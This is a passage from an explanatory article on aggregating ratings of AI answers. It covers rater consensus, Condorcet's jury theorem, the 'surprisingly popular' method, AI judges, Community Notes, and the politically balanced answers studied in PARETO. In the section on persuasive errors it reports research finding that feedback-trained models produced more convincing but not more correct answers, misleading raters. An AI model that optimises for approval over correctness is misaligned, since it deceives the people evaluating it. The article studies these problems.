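If there is one answer key, the first eigenvalue should be much larger than the second. Pothugunta and Lalor treat a low ratio between the two as a sign that consensus is missing. But a high ratio doesn't prove consensus, because two camps with exactly opposite opinions produce the same eigenvalues as a single camp. The two cases differ only in the signs in the first eigenvector, which are the same for all six raters if they share an opinion and opposite for the two camps if they don't.

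The competence formula discards these signs by taking absolute values. Applied to the original table, it gives all six raters a competence of 0.95 or more, and the method returns a consensus score of 3 for every answer, although none of the raters gave any answer a 3. A developer would see six highly competent raters and a pattern that explains 93% of the variance. Developers therefore need to check the signs before calculating the weights.

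### Language models as survey respondents

Pothugunta and Lalor applied the theory to ten language models and to people from ten countries who had taken part in the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs. The researchers asked each model how someone from a given country would answer the survey, using six different prompts, which produced 60 sets of responses per country. Nobody rated the models' answers. The researchers estimated separate consensus answers for people and for models in 12 subject areas.

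The researchers compared how often the two consensus answers matched after rounding, and how much of the variance the strongest pattern explained in each group. A positive difference in the table means the models agreed with each other more than people did. The researchers classified countries as diverse or less diverse by the chance that two random residents belong to different ethnic groups. The diverse countries were Colombia, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru and the United States, and the less diverse ones were Armenia, Germany, Greece, Japan and the Netherlands.

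| Subject | Matching answers: diverse / less diverse | Difference in variance explained (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 80% / 88% | +23 / +12 |
| Religious values | 100% / 80% | +17 / +18 |
| Science and technology | 36% / 48% | +20 / +15 |
| Happiness and well-being | 44% / 36% | −3 / −31 |

On corruption and religion, the models mostly matched the human consensus but overstated its strength, which Pothugunta and Lalor call "consensus inflation". On science and technology, the models agreed with each other more than people did, but usually on a different answer. On well-being in the less diverse countries, people agreed much more than the models did. The well-being questions were about how often respondents' families had gone without things such as food, medicine or shelter, so strong agreement there may reflect similar living conditions rather than shared values.

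Some of the inflation probably comes from the choice of models. Five of the ten are Qwen models, and related models could easily give similar answers. Asking each model the same thing six times could have a similar effect, although the subject area still mattered more than the wording when the researchers analysed each prompt separately. The samples of questions are also small, with only five listed on corruption, so a match of 80% there means about four out of five.

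All of the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. Even so, the results give developers reason to be cautious about replacing human raters with a panel of language models, because close agreement within the panel may reflect the models more than the people they are supposed to represent.

### Checking whether the groups are real

Small and colleagues say that Polis needs at least dozens of people and tens of statements, but that minimum may not provide enough votes to compare the groups on a single statement. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a Taiwanese discussion of AI regulation in which 104 people voted online, and mentions a Polis report that identified five opinion groups. If those groups came from the same 104 people, they averaged about 21 members. If participants also cast only 15.5% of the possible votes, as in the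 median dataset above, each statement would have received about three votes per group. With three votes, the estimated probability of agreement in a group could only be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, so changing one vote would move it by 0.2.

Another weakness of groups found from the ratings is that they will almost always appear to disagree about those ratings. An algorithm that groups people with similar votes will find differences between the groups even if everyone voted at random. A developer can test for this by forming the groups from ratings of half of the answers and comparing them on the other half. Groups that reflect real disagreement should still differ on the second half, provided that both halves concern the same issues.

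The developer can also test the groups by shuffling the data. For each answer, the developer reassigns the ratings at random among the people who rated it, then runs the clustering again. This preserves each answer's average and spread but removes any tendency of the same raters to side with each other from one answer to the next. If the groups in the real data are no more distinct than those in a few hundred shuffled versions, there is no good evidence of camps.

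Groups that pass both tests still need an explanation, because raters who reject the same answers may share a political view or a dislike of long replies. The developer can compare the groups with the raters' stated positions on the issue, and read the reasons that a few people in each group wrote.

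## What agreement shows on a matter of fact

A developer can sort raters into groups to see who disagrees, but on a matter of fact the developer also needs to know who is right. Agreement is evidence of truth only if raters are more likely to agree on a correct answer than on a wrong one. That depends on how much the raters know and on whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

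The classic argument for trusting a majority comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher. As *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) recounts, he used it in 1785 to argue that a decision is more likely to be correct when more people take part. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the conditions of his theorem:

- There are exactly two options, and everyone picks one.
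- Everyone is equally likely to be right.
- That probability is above one half.
- People decide independently, so one person's mistake doesn't make anyone else's more likely.

Under these conditions, a larger group is more likely to have a correct majority, and the probability approaches 100% as the group grows. For an odd number of raters *n*, each right with probability *p*, it is

$$P = \sum_{h=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{h}\, p^h (1-p)^{n-h}$$

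The chance that a majority of raters is right is the sum of the chances that exactly *h* of them are right, for every *h* above half. Suppose 11 raters independently judge whether an AI answer is correct, and each is right with probability 0.6. The chance that exactly six are right is 22.1%, and the chances for seven through 11 are 23.6%, 17.7%, 8.9%, 2.7% and 0.4%. Added together, these give the majority about a 75% chance of being right. If each rater is right with probability 0.4, perhaps because it is a trick question, the majority has only about a 25% chance of being right, and adding more raters lowers that chance further.

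These figures describe majorities in general, but a developer usually has one particular vote to interpret. According to *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026), only the margin then matters. If the majority leads by *d* votes, it is right with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^d}$$

With *p* = 0.6, an 8–3 majority is right about 88% of the time, and a unanimous vote of 11 about 99%. A 6–5 majority is right 60% of the time, the same as a single rater.

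### What shared errors do

Raters of AI answers rarely decide independently. They read the same text, often find the same web page when they check it, and may have grown up with the same misconceptions. Suppose that on four questions in five, each rater is right with probability 0.7. On the remaining questions a common misconception misleads them, and each is right with probability only 0.2. They are still right 60% of the time on average, but the majority does much worse than the theorem predicts:

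| Number of raters | Independent, each right 60% of the time | Independent, each right 40% of the time | Shared misconception on one question in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% | 74% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 80% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 80% |

With 11 raters, the shared misconception hardly changes the overall result, but it makes strong agreement much less trustworthy. If the raters were independent and each right 60% of the time, a majority of nine or more would be right about 95% of the time. With the misconception, such a majority is right about 67% of the time, less often than majorities in general, because the misconception produces so many lopsided votes for the wrong answer.

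*Odds Law* (2026) proves the general rule behind the last row of the table. However many people vote, the majority's error rate can't fall below the probability that something they share pushes their chance of being right below one half. Even shared influences that never do this make extra raters less useful. At a correlation of 0.1 between any two votes, a thousand people are worth about ten independent ones. But *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) points out that groups with the same correlations between pairs of voters can have very different majority accuracies, depending on how all the votes are related.

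### When the minority is right and knows it

Sometimes the people who know the right answer also know that most others don't. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) based a method on this in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*. The capital of Pennsylvania is Harrisburg, but when they asked people whether it is Philadelphia, most said yes, probably because Philadelphia is large and historic. People on both sides were about equally confident, so weighting votes by confidence didn't help. However, those who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree with them, while those who said no expected to be in the minority.

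The "surprisingly popular" method uses these expectations. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer, and the method selects whichever answer gets more votes than people predicted. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, illustrate this with invented numbers for the question of whether Reno, Nevada, is east or west of Los Angeles. Reno is west, although most of Nevada lies east of most of California.

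| Own answer | Share of people | Average prediction for "west" |
|---|---|---|
| West (correct) | 30% | 15% |
| East (wrong) | 70% | 10% |

The average prediction for "west" is 0.3 × 15% + 0.7 × 10% = 11.5%. Since 30% chose it, "west" is surprisingly popular, and the method picks it over the majority's answer.

Prelec and colleagues explain why this should work by imagining two possible worlds. If Philadelphia were the capital, 90% of people would say yes, and if it were not, 60% would. People know these percentages but not which world they live in, so their predictions fall somewhere between 60% and 90%. In the real world only 60% say yes, fewer than predicted. In this model, the method always finds the answer best supported by the available evidence. The researchers also prove that no method could do so from votes and confidence alone, because two questions with opposite answers can produce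 identical votes and confidence.

In tests on 490 questions, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where people mostly predicted a fairly even split, which gave the method little information to use. When professionals judged art prices, the panel did worse than its average member. Shown a $100,000 artwork, an average professional had a 30% chance of valuing it above $30,000. A majority did so only 10% of the time, as the jury theorem predicts when *p* is below one half. Most of the professionals knew that expensive works are rare, and a vote counts that shared knowledge once for every voter.

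The method needs a panel that includes people who know the answer, and its record on predictions is mixed. Rutchick and colleagues had 205 students predict the winners of 216 American football games. The surprisingly popular choice was right in 51.4% of games, and the majority choice in 53.9%. Among students who scored in the top fifth on a football quiz, the method did slightly better than the majority, at 60.2% against 59.0%, a difference of two or three games. Asking people to rate their own expertise worked less well than testing them. The method predicted 71.8% of election races correctly among people who called themselves extremely knowledgeable about politics, compared with 82.7% among people who did well on a political quiz.

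A false belief can also be surprisingly popular. Suppose 20% of raters think the moon landings were faked and expect 30% of others to agree, while the remaining 80% expect only 5% to think so. The average prediction is 10%, below the actual 20%, so the method would conclude that the landings were faked. This example breaks the model's assumption that people know how common each answer would be in each possible world, but real people often misjudge how common a fringe belief is. Prelec and colleagues also warn of deliberate manipulation, since anyone can help their answer by predicting few others will choose it.

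Developers can use the "surprisingly popular" method by asking raters whether a claim in an AI answer is true and what percentage of other raters will call it true. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) extends the method to rankings of several options. But on a value question, an answer that is more popular than raters predicted may show only that people misjudge each other's opinions.

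### Confident and persuasive errors

Well-written AI answers can lead raters to make the same mistake. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, varied how assertive answers sounded and found that assertiveness skewed how many factual errors annotators reported. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people a few minutes to check a model's answers to reading questions and programming tasks. Training the model on human feedback made its answers more convincing but no more correct, and people accepted more of the wrong ones.

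Newer work suggests that the problem persists. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people talked to either a human or an AI adviser, who argued for a claim that might be true or false. Participants rated the AI advisers as more persuasive and more reliable, although 94% of those who talked to one recognised it as an AI. Human advisers did worst when they argued for false claims that they themselves disbelieved. Arguing for a true claim helped human advisers more clearly than it helped AI advisers, so an AI's persuasiveness may be a weaker clue to whether it is right. People were more receptive to an AI adviser with a helpful track record, which is reasonable if they can see the record. Most raters can't, because nobody tells them which of the answers they approved earlier were wrong.

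Confident wording is also a poor sign that an answer is correct. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) put 142 factual questions to language models, each in a complete and a vague version, and had two raters score 5,620 responses. The models expressed no doubt in 75.3% of their wrong answers. Vague questions raised the error rate from 39.1% to 52.0%, but the share of wrong answers that expressed doubt rose only from 22.3% to 27.3%. Overall, expressed doubt distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.56, where guessing gives 0.5, so a rater who judged answers by how confident they sounded would do little better than chance.

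If a persuasive answer lowers each of 11 raters' chance of being right from 60% to 40%, the majority's chance of being right falls from 75% to 25%. Adding more such raters lowers it further, because they read the same persuasive text.

### Agreement among AI judges

Some developers check an AI judge by seeing whether another AI judge agrees with it. Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, shows why this can mislead. Five AI models and two human annotators, a non-expert and a professional team, judged 90 astronomy research questions. They read abstracts of later papers and decided whether those papers had answered each question, partly addressed it, raised it again without resolving it, or ignored it.

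| Who was compared | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| The two human annotators | 0.17 |
| The professional team and each AI model | 0.17 to 0.26 |
| The non-expert and each AI model | −0.03 to 0.10 |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 0.71 |

The two frontier models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, come from different companies but gave the same label to 67 of the 90 questions. A developer who looked only at their agreement would have thought the labels fairly reliable. Two older models had the highest kappa, but part of their agreement came from a shared habit of hardly ever using the label "answered".

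The study shows that two models can agree closely on labels that people with the same instructions apply very differently. It doesn't prove that the frontier models were wrong, because when two careful human readers disagree this much, neither one's labels are a reliable standard for judging the models. Mao attributes the disagreement to the labels, which left too much room to decide how much progress counts as an answer. The study is also small and covers only one field.

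Models may agree, and may make the same errors, because they learned from much of the same text with similar methods. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) estimates how much this limits a committee's accuracy, using error correlations between open-weight models from different families. If each model is right 80% of the time, even a committee of unlimited size would make between 21% and 90% as many errors as a single model, for an error rate of about 4% to 18% instead of 20%. The paper also finds that when the models' errors are more closely correlated on bad items than on good ones, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of quality than a divided vote.

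A better test of the judge uses cases whose answers the developer already knows. Mao paired each question with papers retrieved for a different one, so a good judge should almost never have found relevant follow-up, but GPT-4.1 reported some in 20% of cases. Labels from people who have checked the facts serve the same purpose. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), two AI judges scored the same outputs, and one found a loss of accuracy three to four times as large as the other did. Comparison with human labels showed that the judges favoured texts based on true information, and that this bias was several times larger than the effect that remained under the main judge.

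### Community Notes

Community Notes, a feature of the social media platform X, is the largest test of cross-group agreement on factual claims. Volunteers write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context, and other volunteers rate them "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". X displays a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

The algorithm counts these ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0. In its basic form, it predicts the rating that person *u* gives to note *n* as

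$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here μ is the overall average, and *i*ᵤ is how generous this rater tends to be. The product *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ is the part of the rating that the rater's viewpoint explains. The remainder, *i*ₙ, is the note's helpfulness score. The software learns all these numbers from the ratings, without data on anyone's politics, but Li and Bakker (2026) note in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that the viewpoint factor closely follows the left–right divide.

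We can apply the formula to the two answers from the earlier example by giving the 75 members of group P a factor of +1 and the 25 members of group Q a factor of −1, assuming they are all equally generous, and setting μ at 0.5. Answer 1, with 88% approval in P and 16% in Q, gets a score of 0.02 and a viewpoint factor of 0.36. Answer 2, with 65% and 64%, gets a score of 0.15 and a factor close to zero. Answer 1 no longer benefits from the size of group P. The real algorithm also pulls scores towards zero, which makes it hard for a note with few ratings to reach the threshold for display.

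Cross-group agreement is better evidence of truth than pooled agreement if raters' errors come from political loyalty, because raters on the other side are unlikely to share them. It doesn't protect against errors that both sides make, such as thinking that Philadelphia is a state capital. Requiring it can also keep a true note from the public if one side dislikes what the note says.

The best-known evidence on accuracy is a 2024 study of notes on COVID-19 vaccines, which found 97% of them entirely accurate. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, cite it in support of Community Notes, which they help to run. The result is encouraging, but there are plenty of authoritative sources on vaccines. It also doesn't cover accurate notes that never reached the public.

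Many accurate notes may not be displayed to all users. *Rated Not Helpful* (2024), by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued, examined 283 misleading posts about the US election for which someone had proposed an accurate note. X had not displayed the note to all users on 209 of them (74%). The group chose the posts itself, so the figure may not hold for divisive subjects in general, but most notes on any subject also go undisplayed. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) found that only 9.0% of notes written by people became helpful enough to display between February and early May 2026. Disagreement is one reason, but many notes also have too few ratings. Among notes still waiting for a verdict in June, 54% had fewer than the ten ratings that are in effect needed for display.

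### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let AI models propose notes. Both AI and people write notes, but only people rate them, as *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had recommended. According to Miller and colleagues, X was displaying 86% more notes per day a year later. The largest AI writer, which their own team runs, produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed notes in June 2026. De and colleagues found that 14.1% of AI notes were displayed, a higher share than for notes written by people. The share was only 1.8% for "collaborative notes", which an AI drafts and then revises in response to raters' suggestions, partly because they attracted few ratings.

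Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer from November 2025 to January 2026 and compared 1,614 of its notes with 1,332 human-written notes on the same set of posts. The data included 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones. Li and Bakker describe this advantage as extending across the political spectrum, but their model's estimate for right-leaning raters is only about 0.01.

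Raters could also tick reasons for their ratings. They were more likely to credit the AI notes than the human ones with good sources (58.2% against 51.2%), and less likely to find the AI notes argumentative or biased. But when raters found fault with a note, they called it incorrect in 24.0% of ratings for AI notes and 22.6% for human notes, a difference that could easily be chance. Raters apparently approved of the AI notes for their sourcing and tone, and did not notice fewer errors in them. Li and Bakker compared the reputations of the websites cited and found that the AI's sources scored somewhat higher, but they didn't check whether the notes themselves were true.

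The largest AI note writer selects notes that raters are likely to approve. Its developers trained it on what people had found helpful, and other models discard drafts that raters seem unlikely to approve. One component compares posts with screenshots of the cited sources, which should catch some errors. Another deletes proposed notes that are unlikely to be displayed, sometimes after only three ratings, so a true but divisive note could be deleted before many people have seen it. The 97% figure predates AI-written notes, so it can't show whether notes selected this way are equally accurate.

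### A procedure for factual answers

1. List the factual claims in the answer, separating them from any values or tastes, and check each against a source. The source has to support the claim as well as exist. X's entry test for AI writers checks that links work, but a working link can lead to a page that says something else.
2. Send claims that the sources don't settle to qualified experts. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) argues that there is little reason to expect a large group of voters to be right by default, unless votes count for more when the voter is more competent. Test the experts' competence on questions with known answers, because people's own claims to expertise are unreliable. Show them the bare claim rather than the AI's polished paragraph, and collect their verdicts before they talk to each other.
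3. Report how certain the result is. "Four of five experts think the claim is true" tells readers more than "true". If each expert is right 80% of the time and they judge independently, a 4–1 majority is right about 98% of the time. Experts who learned from the same textbooks share some errors, so that figure is usually too optimistic. If the evidence is thin, record the claim as unsettled and check whether the answer admits it.
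4. Use an AI judge for factual accuracy only after comparing it with checked labels on similar questions, including some to which the obvious answer is wrong. A second AI judge's agreement is not a substitute for this.
5. Ask lay raters about clarity and tone, on which their own reactions are the evidence. Tell them which claims have failed the check, or leave out the wrong answers altogether, and keep their scores separate from the score for accuracy. A single overall score would let a fluent answer make up for a false one.

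## Finding answers that opposing sides both accept

Sources and experts cannot settle which answer to a contested value question is right, but a developer can still look for an answer that people on both sides accept. Similarly, Wikipedia's editors have long aimed, under their neutrality policy, to describe a dispute so that all the major participants agree that the text presents their views accurately, even though they still disagree with each other. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) turned this policy into a rule called maximum equal approval, which can be tested with a survey.

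### Maximum equal approval

Suppose two groups take opposing sides on an issue. Each group's approval score for an answer is its average rating on a five-point scale from 0 to 1, where "strongly disagree" counts as 0, "disagree" as 0.25, and so on up to 1 for "strongly agree". Stray and colleagues write *s*₁(*x*, *y*) and *s*₂(*x*, *y*) for the two groups' scores for answer *y* to question *x*. Their rule has two steps.

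1. Keep only the answers on the Pareto frontier. An answer is on the frontier if no other answer does at least as well with both groups and better with one of them:

$$\mathcal{P}(x) = \{\,y : \text{no } y' \text{ has } s_1(x,y') \ge s_1(x,y) \text{ and } s_2(x,y') \ge s_2(x,y), \text{ with at least one } > \,\}$$

2. Among these, choose the answer with the smallest gap between the groups:

$$y^*_x = \arg\min_{y \in \mathcal{P}(x)} \left| s_1(x,y) - s_2(x,y) \right|$$

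Here are four kinds of answer from PARETO, the dataset Stray and colleagues collected to test the rule, with scores averaged over 20 American political issues. A default answer is what a model writes when nobody tells it which perspective to take.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Gap | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative perspective | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.26 | Yes |
| Liberal perspective | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.28 | Yes |
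| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Grok's default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.01 | No |

The first step eliminates Grok's default because the balanced answer scores 0.08 higher with both sides. The balanced answer then wins the second step easily. Comparing only the gap between the two sides' scores could not have separated these answers, since both have a gap of 0.01. It could even have favoured an answer that both sides strongly disliked, because a score of 0.10 from each side gives a gap of zero.

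The rule could measure imbalance in other ways, such as the ratio of the two scores or the lower of the two. In theory, the choice makes no difference if small changes in wording can shift approval slightly towards either side. Some answer on the frontier will then have exactly equal scores, and the rule will select it under all three measures. But if a developer has tested only a few answers, none may have equal scores, and the rule can then select different answers under different measures.

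The averages in the table only illustrate the rule. The study applied the rule to each issue separately, because an answer style that pleases liberals on ten issues and conservatives on the other ten would look balanced on average even though it isn't balanced on any issue.

### The PARETO study

Stray and colleagues recruited 7,434 participants in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Each participant stated a position on four of the 20 issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. The researchers adapted nearly all of their 200 questions, ten per issue, from Reddit. The questions ranged from neutral ("What are your opinions on gun control?") to strongly charged, such as whether immigration officers could arrest a neighbour who had slammed a door while speaking Spanish.

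Each question had eight answers of about 150 words each, for a total of 1,600 answers. Five were the default answers of GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT 5.4 also wrote one answer from each side's perspective, then condensed the two into a balanced answer. The balanced answer had a short opening, a paragraph of equal length for each side, and a closing remark on the trade-offs. Each side came first in half of the balanced answers.

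On every issue, at least one kind of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. The best answers reached 0.70 with both sides on school vouchers and on constitutional protection for hate speech, but scored lower on abortion and healthcare.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Issues on the frontier | Issues with maximum equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 13 | 2 |
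| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 7 | 3 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15 | 3 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 17 | 12 |

The balanced answer was the best equal-approval answer on 12 of the 20 issues (60%). On average, each side's approval of it was less than 10% lower than its approval of an answer arguing its own case. The drop was much larger on some issues, at 26% among conservatives on abortion and 14% among liberals on moving police funding to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these large drops to people who did not want the answer to include the other side at all.

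Participants also said whether they agreed that the answer was fair. On average, agreement was no more than 2% lower for the balanced answer than for one that took the participant's side. People therefore found an answer arguing their own case about as fair as one that gave both cases, so a developer can't use one side's sense of fairness to check whether an answer is balanced.

The overall result is more reliable than the result for any single issue. Each of the 1,600 answers had about 19 raters, or roughly nine per side, which is too few to compare individual answers. Pooling the ten questions on an issue gives each kind of answer about 93 raters per side. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the margin of error is about 0.06 for each side's average and 0.09 for the gap, so the winner on some issues may well be due to chance. The participants skewed young and female, and people who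 sign up for online studies may be unusually willing to approve of an AI model's answers.

### How default answers lean

The default answers of four of the five models scored higher with liberals than with conservatives. The gap was widest for GPT, at 0.12. General distrust of AI among conservatives probably does not explain the gap, because they approved of the balanced answers almost as much as liberals did, and GPT also generated those answers.

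The lean also depended on the issue. On school vouchers and hate speech, most of the default answers got more approval from conservatives than from liberals. Grok's default answers got more approval from liberals on abortion, affirmative action and universal basic income, and more from conservatives on deportation, transgender athletes and taxes on the wealthy. These leans largely cancel out in Grok's average, so it looks even-handed, but Grok's default answer never had maximum equal approval on any issue.

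Charged questions lowered approval of answers, especially default answers, compared with neutral questions on the same issues. The drop was statistically significant for both somewhat and very charged wording. A developer who tests a model only with carefully worded opinion survey questions will therefore probably overestimate how much people approve of its answers in ordinary use.

The instructions given to a model can also change the lean of its answers. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?* describes an attempt to repeat a *Washington Post* test of ChatGPT. Removing a 30-word limit reduced the share of answers that gave only left-leaning arguments to 62%, and removing the other standing instructions reduced it to 34%. The PARETO defaults had a 150-word limit, the researchers had switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, and companies have since released newer models,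 so users may see answers with a different lean.

### Perceived slant and coverage of viewpoints

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall measured neutrality by asking people which way an answer leaned, rather than by looking for equal approval from both sides. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that they put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and showed the answers to more than 10,000 Americans. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left-wing slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. The perceived slant was strongest for OpenAI, at four times the level for Google, and second strongest for xAI, which makes Grok.

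One Alibaba model argued that the United States should abolish the death penalty but didn't mention victims' families or deterrence, and people saw this answer as left-leaning. When the researchers told models to be neutral, the models acknowledged uncertainty and gave arguments from both sides. People found these answers less biased and of higher quality.

Low slant is a weaker requirement than maximum equal approval. Stray and colleagues point out that a refusal may have no slant and still please nobody. Measuring slant also puts every dispute on a single scale between two parties. But in PARETO, opinions on labor unions and the death penalty followed the liberal–conservative divide only loosely, and most participants mixed liberal and conservative positions across their four issues.

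Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured how many of the reasonable views on a question an answer represents. Their title refers to the Overton window, the range of views that people treat as acceptable in public debate. For one question, the measure is

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number of viewpoints the answer represents}}{\text{number of viewpoints in the Overton window}}$$

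The researchers asked 1,208 Americans to write their views, rate how well eight models' answers represented those views, and vote on other participants' statements. An algorithm adapted from Polis then grouped people by their votes. An answer counted as covering a group's viewpoint if the group gave it an average rating of at least 4 out of 5.

They found six viewpoints on gun control. An answer that represented only two of them, the demand for stricter laws (held by 61% of participants) and a mixed position (held by 5%), would score two out of six, or 0.33. A second version of the measure weights each viewpoint by the share of people who hold it, which raises the score to about 0.66.

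Over 60 questions, the models' average coverage was between 0.35 and 0.41, and they averaged 0.48 on the weighted measure. An answer that satisfied only the largest group on each question would have scored 0.52 on that measure, higher than seven of the eight models. The scores are low partly because the threshold, a rating of 4 out of 5, is strict. That rating corresponds to 0.75 on PARETO's scale, where even the balanced answers averaged below 0.70, although approving of an answer is not quite the same as feeling represented by it.

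Stray and colleagues object that adding another perspective always improves coverage, even though readers may dislike the addition or the extra length. Fitting all six views on gun control into 150 words leaves 25 words for each. Measuring coverage helps identify whose views an answer omits, but it doesn't help decide when to stop adding views.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their scores with the slant ratings for the seven models and 15 questions that both studies included. Models with higher coverage tended to be rated as more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and neutrality. OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest coverage on these questions, and the slant study ranked it the second most slanted model. The researchers see a possible trade-off between neutrality and representation. But with only seven models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong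 about a third of the time.

### The Habermas Machine

The methods above all compare finished answers. A model can also write a text for one particular group and revise it in response to the group's objections. Google DeepMind built such a system and named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who studied how citizens reason together in public. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on social and political questions. It works as follows:

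1. The members of a group write down their opinions on a question.
2. A language model, which the researchers had trained for this task, turns these opinions into several candidate statements for the whole group.
3. A reward model predicts how far the participants would endorse each statement, and the system uses these predictions to find one that is likely to have broad support.
4. Participants criticise the statement, and the language model revises it, taking account of objections from the minority.

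The study had 5,734 participants. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), about 56% preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. Participants also rated the AI's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were less divided afterwards, but people who had only shared their opinions with each other were not.

High endorsement at the end is therefore partly a result of people changing their minds. Someone who asks a chatbot about abortion has not been through that process and may not accept a statement that a group accepted after an hour of discussion. People can also endorse a statement without deeply believing it. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes common ground as the propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, which need not be deep personal beliefs.

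*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises several later criticisms. Volpe argues that a system built to maximise consensus conflicts with the idea of deliberation as free communication between citizens, and that Habermas himself did not want people to steer discussions towards consensus. Palomo Hernández objects that the choice of training data, goal and method of combining opinions already reflects a view of what deliberation is for. She and Oleart also criticise the belief that technology can solve political problems, because they think this belief takes the politics out of them. BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the statistics but argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic debate.

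Two practical limits matter more to a developer. As *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes, the Habermas Machine does not give participants information, so a group that shares a factual error could easily endorse a statement containing it. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a separate study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if an AI model ran it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. However, the participants did not see any AI-written statements, and might have judged them more favourably than the idea of AI-run deliberation.

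Volpe and BLOG@CACM mainly criticize the use of AI in democratic decisions, so their criticisms apply less to a developer who only wants to write an acceptable answer. Palomo Hernández's objection also applies to maximum equal approval, because giving both sides equal weight is a political choice.

### False balance and factual accuracy

Critics of balanced answers worry about false balance, which presents a weak position as if it were as credible as a strong one. Participants in PARETO clearly disliked only 4% of the balanced answers they rated, and they gave false balance as one of their reasons in 10% of those cases, or about 15 times in some 3,700 ratings. But someone who doesn't know the evidence may not notice false balance, and so wouldn't complain about it.

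Stray and colleagues reply that they chose disputes over values, where no evidence could show that one side is simply wrong. They also suggest that their rule should make answers more factually accurate, because each side will object to misleading arguments from the other. They leave this hypothesis for future work, and nobody has tested it.

The rule can favor an answer that leaves out a fact one side finds embarrassing. Suppose an answer about carbon taxes includes a fact that embarrasses opponents of the tax, and scores 0.72 with supporters and 0.58 with opponents. Without the fact, it scores 0.66 with both. Both versions are on the frontier, since each scores higher than the other with one side, but the rule selects the version without the fact. Community Notes has the same weakness, and neither method catches an error that both sides believe.

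Hall, one of the researchers who measured slant, accepts that some facts and principles should take priority over how neutral an answer seems. So besides removing answers that fail a factual check, a developer can decide, before anyone rates the answers, which facts they must include.

### Blandness

An answer that says very little gives neither side much to object to. A bland answer drops off the Pareto frontier if a more substantial one does better with both sides, but not if both sides prefer the bland answer.

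In PARETO, participants clearly liked 42% of the balanced answers they rated, compared with 37% of the defaults. But their comments on these answers give the blandness objection some support. They mentioned evidence for 3% of the balanced answers and 10% of the defaults, and factual accuracy for 13% and 24%. They also praised the balanced answers less often for clarity and for explaining real-world effects. Among the few balanced answers that participants disliked, 18% drew complaints about generic content and 20% about poor clarity, compared with 15% and 10% of the disliked defaults. A language model sorted the comments into these categories, so small differences may mean little.

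Some of the blandness comes from the format, since fitting an opening, two arguments and a conclusion into 150 words leaves little room for evidence. Stray and colleagues want answers to follow John Stuart Mill's advice to consider opposing views in their most persuasive form, and they expect raters to reject a weak version of their own side's case. A developer could test this by giving raters both the short answer and a longer one with evidence for each side.

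### Who counts as a side

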